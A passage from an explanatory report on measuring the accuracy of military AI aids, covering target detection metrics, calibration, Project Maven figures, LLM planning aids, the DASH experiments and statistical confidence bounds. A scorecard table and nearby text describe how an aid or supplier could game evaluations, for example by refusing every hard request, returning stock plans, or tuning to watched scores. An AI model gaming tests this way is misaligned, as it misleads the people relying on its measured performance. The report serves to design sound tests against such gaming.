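A could truthfully advertise 97.9 percent accuracy, even though more than two-thirds of the tiles the aid flags for B's analysts contain no military vehicle. Overall accuracy is high because 99 percent of all tiles contain no vehicle, and most of those are easy to classify. A system that never flagged anything would get all 9,900 of those tiles right and score 99 percent, higher than the aid, while missing every vehicle. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless when targets are rare. A commander worried about missed tanks needs to know the sensitivity, and an analyst deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know the precision. B should ask for the four counts and calculate these measures itself.

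Measuring accuracy this way assumes that somebody has recorded the right answers correctly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label its training pictures. The labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. Labelling is still a problem, she said, although the government now has a $700 million contract for that work alone.

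Labeling errors distort a test even more when targets are rare. Suppose B's staff wrongly mark 1 percent of the empty tiles in the invented case as holding a vehicle. That adds 99 nonexistent vehicles to the 100 real ones. The aid correctly reports nearly all of those 99 tiles as empty, but the test counts these answers as misses, so the aid's measured sensitivity falls from 90 percent to 46 percent.

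### Why precision changes with prevalence

Suppose an enemy division moves into the area and prevalence rises from 1 percent to 10. Of the 10,000 tiles, 1,000 now hold a vehicle, and the aid flags 900 of them. It also raises 180 false alarms on the other 9,000. Precision is now 900 ÷ 1,080, or 83 percent, although the model has not changed. Overall accuracy falls slightly, to 97.2 percent.

Odds are the easiest way to see why. At 1 percent prevalence, the odds that a tile holds a vehicle are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at the aid's output. The aid flags 90 percent of tiles with a vehicle and 2 percent of tiles without one, so a flag multiplies those odds by 45. They become 45 to 99, which is 31 percent. At 10 percent prevalence the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 45 to 9, or 83 percent. Written as a formula:

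Precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A partner should therefore never accept a precision figure without the prevalence of vehicles in the test set. Testers often include many vehicles in their sets. In a set where half the tiles held a vehicle, the invented aid would have a precision of 98 percent. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to the field better, but only if vehicles and empty ground look much the same there as in the test. If an army disperses and hides its tanks, both prevalence and sensitivity fall.

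Precision also falls as a campaign succeeds. If the coalition destroys or drives off 90 of the original 100 vehicles, the aid will find nine of the remaining ten and still raise about 200 false alarms a day, so only about 4 percent of its flags will be right. An analyst who still trusted the flags as much as in the first week would be trusting them far too much.

### What a score of 90 percent is worth

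The aid also attaches a confidence score to each flag. These scores have good probability calibration if they match how often the flags are right, so that flags scored at 90 percent are right about nine times in ten. B's analysts could then spend most of their time on flags scored at 60 percent and little on those at 95. If flags scored at 90 percent turned out to be right only six times in ten, the scores could still be useful, because B could relabel them as 60. But it would be dangerous to rely on scores that nobody had compared with results.

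B can make the comparison with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each tile, B takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if there was a vehicle or 0 if there wasn't, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average over all the tiles, and lower is better. If the aid gives ten tiles a probability of 90 percent and nine hold a vehicle, the Brier score is 0.09. If only six do, it is 0.33. Had the aid given those ten tiles 60 percent, matching the share that held a vehicle, the score would have been 0.24, so overstating confidence makes the score worse.

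Expected calibration error measures the mismatch more directly. B sorts the tiles into bands by score, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent. In each band it finds the gap between the average score and the share of tiles that really held a vehicle. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tiles:

Expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (tiles in the band ÷ all tiles) × |share with a vehicle − average score|

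Both measures can make a system look better than it is when targets are rare. In the invented case, 1 percent of the tiles hold a vehicle, so a useless aid that gave every tile a score of 1 percent would have an expected calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent. Or suppose the aid gives all 288 of its flags a score of 90 percent, although only 31 percent are right, and gives every unflagged tile 0.1 percent, which is about correct. The scores that analysts see are 59 percentage points too high, but the expected calibration error across all 10,000 tiles is only 1.7 points. B should therefore ask for the error among the flags alone.

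Scores also depend on the prevalence at which A tuned them. Suppose half the tiles in A's tuning set held a vehicle, and a score of 90 percent was right nine times in ten. In B's area, where 1 tile in 100 holds a vehicle, the odds calculation shows that the same score would be right about one time in twelve.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article about AI and friendly fire, proposes that screens show the likely calibration error next to each score, such as 92 percent plus or minus 15. That would be better than a bare 92 percent, but an average error over thousands of tiles may be a poor guide to a particular patch of forest, and few analysts would know how to use it. A plain count would probably help them more, such as "20 of the last 50 forest tiles flagged with this score contained a vehicle."

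### Conditions hidden inside an average

Suppose that 80 of the 100 vehicles in the invented case stand in open desert and 20 stand under trees. The aid finds 78 of the desert vehicles and 12 of those under trees. Its overall sensitivity is still 90 percent, but it is 97.5 percent in the desert and only 60 percent under trees, where B's troops are. False alarms can cluster too, and most of the 198 might come from one farming district full of tractors.

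Gaps this wide seem realistic given Maven's history. According to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, and that the Philippine rate was 30 percent or lower.

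In Ukraine the models couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so nobody could use them to judge whether a strike had worked. Manson says detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Maven team collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models. Scores began to recover, but this took time, and commanders can least tolerate delay in the opening days of a war.

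Accuracy also depends on the sensor. Manson describes boats with a single camera, where a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. A model that works well with a clean lens may fail on the same ship in the same light a minute later because the lens is wet.

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a good result may also fail to carry over because a model's output depends on its training data in complicated ways. For instance, nobody could have used the Afghan results to work out the size of the drop in the Philippines.

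Partners therefore need separate counts for each terrain, type of weather, sensor and vehicle, but they can't get counts for every combination. Four terrains, four types of weather, three sensors and ten vehicle types make 480 combinations, and the invented case has only 100 vehicles a day to spread among them. B should pick the few combinations its forces are most likely to meet, make sure the test has enough vehicles in each, and treat the others as untested.

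### Vehicles that belong to an ally

A model trained on one nation's pictures may also do badly on another nation's equipment. Small Wars Journal gives the hypothetical example of a coalition partner that drives the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. If every T-72 in the training pictures belonged to an enemy, the model has learned to link that shape with the label "hostile" and might give the partner's tank that label with 89 percent confidence. The score reflects how closely the tank resembles those in the training pictures.

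A model may also have no label for an ally's vehicle. If invented nation C's armoured car isn't among the possible answers, a model that has to pick one will pick something else, perhaps an enemy vehicle of about the same size. A's own tests would be unlikely to reveal this if they included only vehicles A already knew. Patriot's testers left a similar gap by testing it so little against friendly aircraft.

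The problem would barely affect the overall figures. If C owned five of the 100 vehicles and the aid missed all five, it could still reach 90 percent sensitivity by finding 90 of the other 95. Detecting C's vehicles might lead to a worse outcome than missing them. The invented aid is meant to flag military vehicles of any nationality, so a flag on C's tank counts as a true positive, but an analyst who takes "military vehicle" to mean "enemy vehicle" could help to kill C's soldiers. If the partners want software to tell friend from enemy, they need a separate test with its own right answers.

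Small Wars Journal calls for such systems to pass tests on allied, captured and repurposed equipment, with degraded and deceived sensors, before they leave controlled testing. It acknowledges that the necessary pictures are expensive and slow to collect. C would also have to supply many of them, and might hesitate because pictures that train A's software to recognise C's vehicles would be just as useful to an enemy who stole them. C could instead bring its pictures to a neutral site, as B did with its sealed test. C would then learn how often the aid misidentifies its vehicles, but A could not use the pictures to fix the problem.

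### Maven's published figures

Public accuracy figures for Maven are hard to compare because they are rarely defined. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials in December 2017. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

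These claims don't necessarily conflict. The trials that Trajectory Magazine describes took place in the Middle East, while Kraus is discussing Somalia. The measures may also differ. Kraus's figure sounds like precision, while the 80 percent could be overall accuracy or the share of detected objects with the right label. The invented aid is 97.9 percent accurate but has a precision of 31 percent, so two very different figures for the same system can both be correct.

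The best-known comparison with people is still from 2024, when Maven scored about 60 percent and human analysts scored 84. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Maven's training data came largely from deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. The article doesn't specify whether the scores measure finding objects or naming them once found. CSIS distinguishes Maven's target-recognition models from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their output along with much else, and the 60 percent figure can only describe the models.

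These numbers are out of date, but people still cite them as current. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reported during the 2026 campaign that Maven's accuracy "hovers around 60%". That figure is too old to be used for or against the software in use over Iran.

No later published figure allows the same comparison. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. That rate is useful for planning, since a search of 100 square kilometres would leave analysts with about 1,000 false detections to clear. But the review doesn't report how many real objects Maven found in the same area. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff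 a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. She said accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Much of this evidence comes from Manson's reporting, so the interview and the reviews don't independently confirm each other.

### Some errors matter more than others

The invented aid makes 208 errors a day. A rival that found only 80 of the 100 vehicles but raised only 50 false alarms would make 70, about a third as many. The rival may well be better if the aid's false alarms lead to strikes on farmers. But if analysts catch nearly all the false alarms, these mainly take up the analysts' time. At 72 seconds each, the aid's 198 false alarms take just under four hours to check. B might gladly spend that time to find ten more vehicles.

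Weighting the errors makes the choice explicit. If B regards one miss as equal to five false alarms, the aid's weighted error total is 10 × 5 + 198 = 248 and the rival's is 20 × 5 + 50 = 150, so the rival is better. If one miss equals 20 false alarms, the totals are 398 and 450, and the aid is better. The two are equal when a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Partners can also use such weights to choose a decision threshold. Giving every miss the same weight is still crude, because a missed air-defence launcher matters far more than a missed supply truck on a day when B's aircraft will fly overhead.

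Some of the worst mistakes don't appear in the confusion matrix. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

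Whoever the men were, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, and a tester would record a true positive. If Barakat's account is true, the error was in people judging that they were allowed to attack the vehicle, and a more sensitive system would only have shown the commander more vehicles. A coalition needs to record that judgement separately from detection and measure how often people get it right.

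### The people the aid would replace or help

Whether 90 percent sensitivity is good depends on how well B would do without the aid. If B's analysts can find 95 of the 100 vehicles by eye in the time available, the aid on its own does worse than they do. If they have time to look at only a tenth of the tiles, it finds far more than they would. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also argued that comparing the algorithms with people was unfair, because an algorithm can search areas that no group of people could cover and then pass what it finds to a person for checking.

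A comparison of analysts and software should give both the same area to search and the same deadline. In the 2024 figures, analysts scored 84 percent and Maven scored 60 percent. Suppose those figures measured the share of objects found, the objects were evenly spread, and analysts had time to search only a tenth of the area while Maven searched all of it. Analysts would then find 8.4 percent of all the objects, and Maven would find 60 percent.

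Anecdotes are a poor substitute for measured accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, while Maven found him in under a second when its developers ran it on the same video. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Both cases show that software can help, but people remember them because the software did well, and neither account includes how often it detected people who weren't there. In the 2024 tests, the machine was worse than humans on average, although a member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

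For a decision-support system, the most useful comparison is usually between people working alone and people working with the software. The result depends on how the people and the software divide the work. If B's analysts check only the invented aid's flags, they can remove false alarms but can't recover the ten vehicles it missed. Suppose they accept 85 of the 90 correct flags and eight of the 198 false ones. Precision rises from 31 percent for the aid alone to 91 percent for the analysts and aid together, but sensitivity falls from 90 percent to 85 percent.

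Sensitivity can rise if analysts also search for themselves. If the 2024 figures are again read as shares of objects found, Maven missed 40 percent and people missed 16 percent. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss the same 6.4 percent of objects, and a team that kept every find from either would reach about 94 percent. A weaker detector can therefore improve a stronger analyst's results. In practice the gain would be smaller because a well-hidden tank is hard for both to find, and it could disappear if analysts stopped searching properly because they expected the software to do it. The team would also collect the false alarms of both.

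There is even less evidence about the final outcome. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017. A rise in deaths afterwards wouldn't prove that the software caused them, since the number of strikes and the choice of targets can change for other reasons. Shabibi adds that how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

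B can run a better comparison on a small scale. It could divide its analysts into two groups of similar skill and give both the same sealed tiles and deadline, with only one group using the aid. B would then count each group's misses and false alarms, separately for desert and forest, and run the aid alone on the same tiles. If the group with the aid found more vehicles in the desert but fewer in the forest, B would have good reason to use the aid in the desert and keep searching the forest by eye.

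## Measuring accuracy when the system writes plans or assessments

In an invented coalition of nations A, B and C, B can compare its two groups of analysts because somebody knows which tiles contain a vehicle, but no such answer key exists for a plan. Suppose the coalition adds a planning aid that reads intelligence reports and the detection aid's flags, summarises the situation and drafts courses of action. The aid proposes shelling a river crossing to stop an enemy battalion. The coalition does so, and the battalion never crosses. The shelling may have stopped it, or its commander may never have meant to cross. Because the coalition carried out only one plan, it can't observe what another would have achieved.

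Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data and computing power can often bring us closer to, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. An intelligence summary contains both. Its statements about where a battalion was yesterday are true or false, but its estimate of what the battalion will do may remain open to dispute even after the war. What the summary should include also depends on what the commander has to decide.

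Even a plan contains many questions with definite answers, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach the crossing and return. Testers can check those answers directly, in this case with arithmetic, and keep expert judgement for the rest.

### What testers can check without an answer key

Factual support is the share of a text's claims that its sources back up. To measure it, a tester splits each sentence into small claims and looks for each one in the reports. Suppose the invented aid writes that 12 tanks reached the northern bridge on Tuesday. That sentence makes claims about a number, a place and a day. If the reports give the same place and day but only nine tanks, two of the three claims have support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for statements that language models make up, scores long answers this way.

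A summary can score 100 percent on the share of its claims that are supported by leaving out anything difficult. Bang and colleagues guard against this by also comparing the number of supported claims with a target of 32 per answer. For military use, analysts would do better to list beforehand the facts a commander must know. If a summary includes eight of ten such facts but omits an air-defence battery, it should lose marks even though every sentence is true. Supported claims can also be false. An aid that repeats an out-of-date report about a base gets full marks for support but still misleads its reader.

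Hard constraints are limits that a plan may not break, such as fuel, weapon range, closed airspace and the rules of engagement. A simple program can check many of them. The score should be the share of plans that break none, because the average share of constraints met can be high even when no commander could use any of the plans. For example, if every plan meets 19 of its 20 constraints, the average is 95 percent, but the share of plans that break none is zero.

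Consistency matters because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different plans. A tester can submit one problem ten times, changing the wording and the order of the reports, and compare the action that the aid recommends first. If it recommends holding the near bank eight times and striking across a border twice, 29 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, or 64 percent. Staff often want several options, so one answer can reasonably include different plans, but the aid's first recommendation should not change because a word was replaced with a synonym.

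Some inconsistencies are far more dangerous than others. The partners could grade each recommended action on a scale of force, from watching to an attack across a border. They could then test whether irrelevant changes, such as swapping the names of two countries or putting the request in C's language, move the recommendation up the scale. They should record the most forceful recommendation as well as the average. An aid that always proposes a limited strike can have the same average as one that alternates between watching and all-out attack, but the first is much safer to use. Consistency doesn't show that the recommendations are good, since an aid could recommend the same bad plan every time.

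### Made-up facts and the willingness to abstain

Sometimes the best answer a system can give is that the reports don't contain one. HalluLens is the benchmark cited most prominently on this point in the 2026 debate about military AI. War on the Rocks used it to argue that the most advanced models hallucinate, or make things up, on 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and describe nonexistent things as real in up to 94 percent of cases.

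The 85 and 94 percent figures are genuine, but the description of them is wrong. Bang and colleagues published the benchmark in April 2025 and tested 13 models, none newer than 2024. Ten were open models, several of them small. The 85 percent came from Qwen2.5-7B and the 94 percent from Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each and were never at the frontier. Asked about made-up animals, plants and medicines, Mistral-7B treated 94.74 percent of them as real, compared with 11.48 percent for Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model.

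The 27 percent figure, for the same large Llama model, needs a different correction because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model attempted. Out of 1,000 questions, all of which had an answer in Wikipedia, the model refused about 568, got 316 right and got 116 wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused only about 41 and got 526 right, but it got 433 wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A staff that can look up a missing fact in a minute would probably prefer the model that refuses more. A supplier could advertise whichever rate made its product look better, so partners should ask for separate counts of refusals, right answers and wrong answers.

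These questions also made the models answer from memory, whereas a planning aid usually works from documents. Summarising a supplied news article is closer to what a staff officer would ask for, and Bang and colleagues report that in December 2024 many leading models did this with error rates below 5 percent. GPT-4o's was 1.5 percent. But they also describe FaithEval, a test in which the supplied documents contradict each other or lack the answer, and the models often gave confident wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty. Intelligence reports often contradict each other, so the news-article figure probably understates the error rate a planning aid would have. The Wikipedia figures probably overstate it and are certainly out of date.

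A partner can build a better test from its own material. B could take 20 sets of reports, remove from ten of them a fact that the plan depends on, such as the weight a bridge can carry, and ask the invented aid to write a plan from each set. B would then count how often the aid points out the missing fact in those ten sets, and how often it refuses to write a plan from the ten complete ones.

### The DASH 3 experiment

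Nobody has found a way to test the overall quality of a plan without asking experts. The best-known recent attempt is the US Air Force's third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3), held in Las Vegas in September 2025. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, six companies and one Air Force software team brought tools for drafting courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators worked with them.

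Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The operators had an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

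Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told DVIDS that the software could generate a course of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. People typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators considered 97 percent of the best machine solutions viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the human ones. Ohlund also said the tools were up to 90 percent faster, although a cut from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95 percent of the time. His team observed no hallucinations, but evaluators rejected a few plans even from the best tool, so it still made errors.

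### How far the 97 percent goes

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force judged the plans. The Air Force also organised the experiment and would like to buy the kind of software it was testing, so an ally would want to know who the judges were and what they counted as viable. Public accounts of the result leave this out, along with whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A judge who expects the software to do well may overlook a vague route that she would mark down in a captain's plan, and one who distrusts software may do the opposite.

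The accounts also omit the number of plans behind each percentage. A score of 97 percent could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 291 out of 300, and the first is much weaker evidence. Even a large number of plans may cover only a few problems. If a tool writes 50 versions of one sensible plan for an airstrike, the judges learn little about how well it would plan to protect a drifting ship.

The bigger problem is that 97 percent describes the best machine results, while 48 percent seems to describe human plans in general. Picking the winner after the test makes it look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the best of the seven would score about 93 percent on average by luck alone. Luck can't easily explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but the gap between the average tool and the average person could be much smaller,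 and the best human team may have done far better than 48. A fair comparison would use the average for both. Alternatively, the Air Force could choose the best tool and the best team in one round and compare them on new problems in the next.

The conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund acknowledged. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and the problems fell outside that training. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. All of them worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the narrative parts for its software. In a coalition, somebody would have to do that work for three nations' documents, perhaps every day, and any comparison of speed should include the time it takes.

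The result supports the narrower claim that, with well-prepared data, at least one tool produced acceptable plans for unfamiliar problems far more often than people under pressure did. This is useful to know because staffs face unfamiliar problems in war. Ohlund attributed part of the difference to people forgetting or confusing details of the briefing, which the best software didn't do. But he considered none of the tools ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step independently went right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrected any errors, only 67 percent of plans would be free of faults after all 13 steps.

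Viable may also be a low bar. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the American operators, told DVIDS that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and that this increased her trust in the system. That seems reasonable if she means trusting the tool to produce first drafts, but it would be a mistake to extend that trust to a finished plan.

### Other rounds of the series

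DASH 1, in April 2025, had a design closer to what a coalition needs, because it compared people working alone with people using the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then similar but not identical ones with prototype software. They had to work out which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. Average decision time fell seven-fold, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were on par with human ones. Practice may account for some of the gain, since everyone did the unaided part first, and the test could have measured this effect by having half the teams start with the software.

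DASH 2, held that summer, was about choosing a weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools were again about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and the organisers said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. They apparently worked this out after seeing the failures, so the fix needs to be tested on new problems before anyone relies on the higher figure.

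Major General Robert Claude sounded less satisfied with the same round. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's were completely viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he called the errors subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed without regard to the weather. His account is compatible with the more favorable one if human plans failed about as often. But a plan with the wrong sensor looks as polished as a good one, so it takes an expert to notice the error.

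DASH 3 couldn't test weather properly. DVIDS reports that the simulation didn't fully include it, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. We can therefore learn little from the 97 percent figure about whether developers had fixed the weakness that Claude described in DASH 2.

Quantity was another selling point of DASH 2. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent 72 seconds on each solution would need 120 hours to read one company's output. After the first handful, ranking the good solutions at the top matters more than generating others. In an earlier experiment by the same Air Force group, evaluators used a more useful measure, which they called completeness. DVIDS quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon as saying that they checked whether the software had considered all the available assets,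 so that it didn't ignore options that were physically possible and tactically sound.

The later rounds have been more ambitious but have produced less public evidence about quality. In May 2026 the Air Force chained three tools from different companies, which identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and drafted courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes one captain as saying the team needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could do five or six with the software. Ohlund said analysis of the data was continuing. Scoring each tool separately matters more when tools are chained, because the last tool can write a sound plan for attacking an object that the first one misidentified.

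Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes another round in July, in which the teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that experienced operators from the host unit wrote the scenarios and that the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. Companies could see measurements from each trial as it happened. That is sensible for developing software, but it makes the trials a poor basis for certification, because a company that watches its score can learn to raise it without improving the plans. The organisers have published no viability figure for either 2026 round. Ohlund now wants to set problems with "no perfect answer", for which a single percentage will be even less informative.

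### A panel that an ally could believe

B could learn more from a small panel than from a large experiment whose judging it can't inspect. Officers from all three invented nations would rate plans written by staff alone, by the planning aid alone, and by staff using the aid. A clerk would first put every plan into the same format and remove anything that revealed its author. Each officer would rate the plans separately, against written criteria, and give a reason for every rejection.

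The partners should then check whether the judges agree with each other by more than chance. Suppose two judges each approve 90 percent of the plans. If they approved plans at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time, because both would approve 81 percent and both would reject 1 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

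If the judges agree on 85 percent of the plans, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two judges therefore have barely any common idea of a viable plan, despite the high agreement rate. They may have good reason to disagree, though. C's officers might reject a plan because C's law forbids it, so the partners should read the reasons before they blame the judges.

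### Judging the staff instead of the text

All these measures assess the plan itself. Pfaff, with his standard of fit, would instead assess how well people and software adapt together, and this approach has some merit. A flawed draft that leads a staff to question whether the enemy wants the bridge at all may be more useful than a sound draft that they adopt without reading. A staff also doesn't have to be right every time, just as predators, Pfaff points out, only have to catch enough prey to survive.

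A predator learns how much success is enough by going hungry, but Pfaff doesn't offer a minimum accuracy figure that would let B refuse a planning aid or require A to improve one. Without that figure, every failure can be treated as a chance to learn, and no result is bad enough to fail the system.

The partners could set a pass mark by comparing two similar staffs, one with the planning aid and one without. In an exercise, the directors give both staffs the same false assumption, such as that a bridge can carry tanks. An hour later they send a report that contradicts it and time how long each staff takes to change its plan. The staff with the aid passes if it changes course at least as quickly as the other. This test captures only a little of what Pfaff means by adaptation, and one comparison would prove nothing because one staff may have the better chief. Results from a dozen exercises,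 with the staffs taking turns to use the aid, would give B a reason to accept or reject it.

### A scorecard for the invented planning aid

The hypothetical partners could test the planning aid on 40 problems, ten of which lack a vital fact. They would write the problems after A had finalized the version under test, and would not show them to A's developers.

| Measure | How the partners score it | How a supplier could game it | Defence |
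|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support | Share of claims that the supplied reports support | Have the aid write only short, safe statements | Also count how many of the commander's essential facts appear |
| Hard constraints | Share of plans that break no limit on a written list | Leave out details, so that there is nothing to check | Treat a missing route, time or fuel figure as a failure |
| Expert viability | Share of anonymous plans that judges from each nation accept | Imitate the judges' favourite style, or submit the best of many drafts | Change the judges and score only the first plan |
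| Consistency | Share of problems on which ten repeated or reworded requests lead to the same first choice | Return one cautious stock plan to everything | Add pairs of problems in which one changed fact should change the plan |
| Abstention | Share of the ten incomplete problems on which the aid identifies the gap | Refuse every hard request | Count refusals on the 30 complete problems too |
| Effect on staff | Time to drop a false assumption, with and without the aid | Attach so many warnings that staff keep changing their minds | Add reports that should not change the plan |

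The partners shouldn't add these scores together, because a well-written plan could then score well even if it would leave an aircraft without fuel. Suppose that on the 30 complete problems, 28 of the aid's plans break no hard constraint and 96 percent of its claims have support. The judges accept 21 of the aid's plans, 20 of the plans staff write alone and 25 of the plans staff write with the aid. On the ten incomplete problems, the aid identifies the gap four times and invents the missing fact six times.

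B could reasonably let its staff draft with this aid, since people and the aid did better together than either did alone. It should run every draft through a separate program that checks the hard constraints, because two plans in 30 broke one. Before anyone asks for a plan, an officer should confirm that the reports contain the facts the plan will depend on, because the aid can't be relied on to detect missing facts.

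## How much testing supports a claim

The hypothetical planning aid broke a hard constraint in two of its 30 plans, or about 7 percent. On another 30 problems of the same kind, it might have broken one in none of its plans, or in five. A measured score is only an estimate of the rate that unlimited testing would find, and in a small test that estimate can be far off.

A confidence bound shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie above the observed one. If the planning aid broke a constraint in more than about 20 percent of its plans, it would break one in two or fewer of 30 test plans less than 5 percent of the time. The partners can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 20 percent. The 95 percent describes the method rather than this particular aid. Testers who always calculate their bounds this way will make a false claim at most one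 time in 20. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for statisticians from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the example of a client who gets three successes in six tries and concludes that the success rate is 50 percent. With 90 percent confidence, the client can say only that the rate lies between 15 and 85 percent.

For the invented detection aid, B should ask for the lowest sensitivity that the results support:

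| Terrain | Vehicles found | Measured sensitivity | Lower bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 of 100 | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| Open desert | 78 of 80 | 97.5 percent | 92 percent |
| Under trees | 12 of 20 | 60 percent | 39 percent |

The aid scored poorly on vehicles under trees, and a test with only 20 of them is too small to rule out that it misses more than half of such vehicles.

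### Runs without a failure

Some faults are so serious that a partner wants to see none. Suppose the invented coalition's software has to keep the exercise label on every practice picture that passes from A to B. Testers send practice pictures through it and count the lost labels. B has to decide how many pictures must arrive with their labels before it can believe that the software is reliable.

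Call the chance of success on each trial R. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. With R at 0.9, the chance of 28 successes in a row is 5.2 percent and the chance of 29 is 4.7 percent. Software that was only 90 percent reliable, or worse, would therefore get through 29 trials less than 5 percent of the time. A tester who sees 29 successes and no failures can claim at least 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. The general rule is:

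Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

Quality Digest gives the version for any confidence level C, which is n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R. At 95 percent confidence the results are:

| Reliability claimed | Trials needed with no failures | Failures the claim still allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 1,000 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 500 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 100 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | 10 |

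Dividing three by the claimed failure rate gives roughly the number of trials, all without a failure, needed to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, requires about ten times as many trials. Even at 99.9 percent, a system that processes 10,000 tiles a day could lose ten labels daily.

A tester can still support the claim after a failure, but only by running more trials. Showing 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 46 trials with one failure or 61 with two. The two percentages are easy to mix up. The summary of Collins's guide gives 29 trials for a client who wants 95 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, which takes 45.

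Testers also have to set the number of trials in advance. Suppose A plans 29 trials, sees one failure and runs 17 more trials to reach 46. Software that is only 90 percent reliable then has two chances to pass, and would pass about 7 percent of the time instead of 5.

### Why these counts are too low

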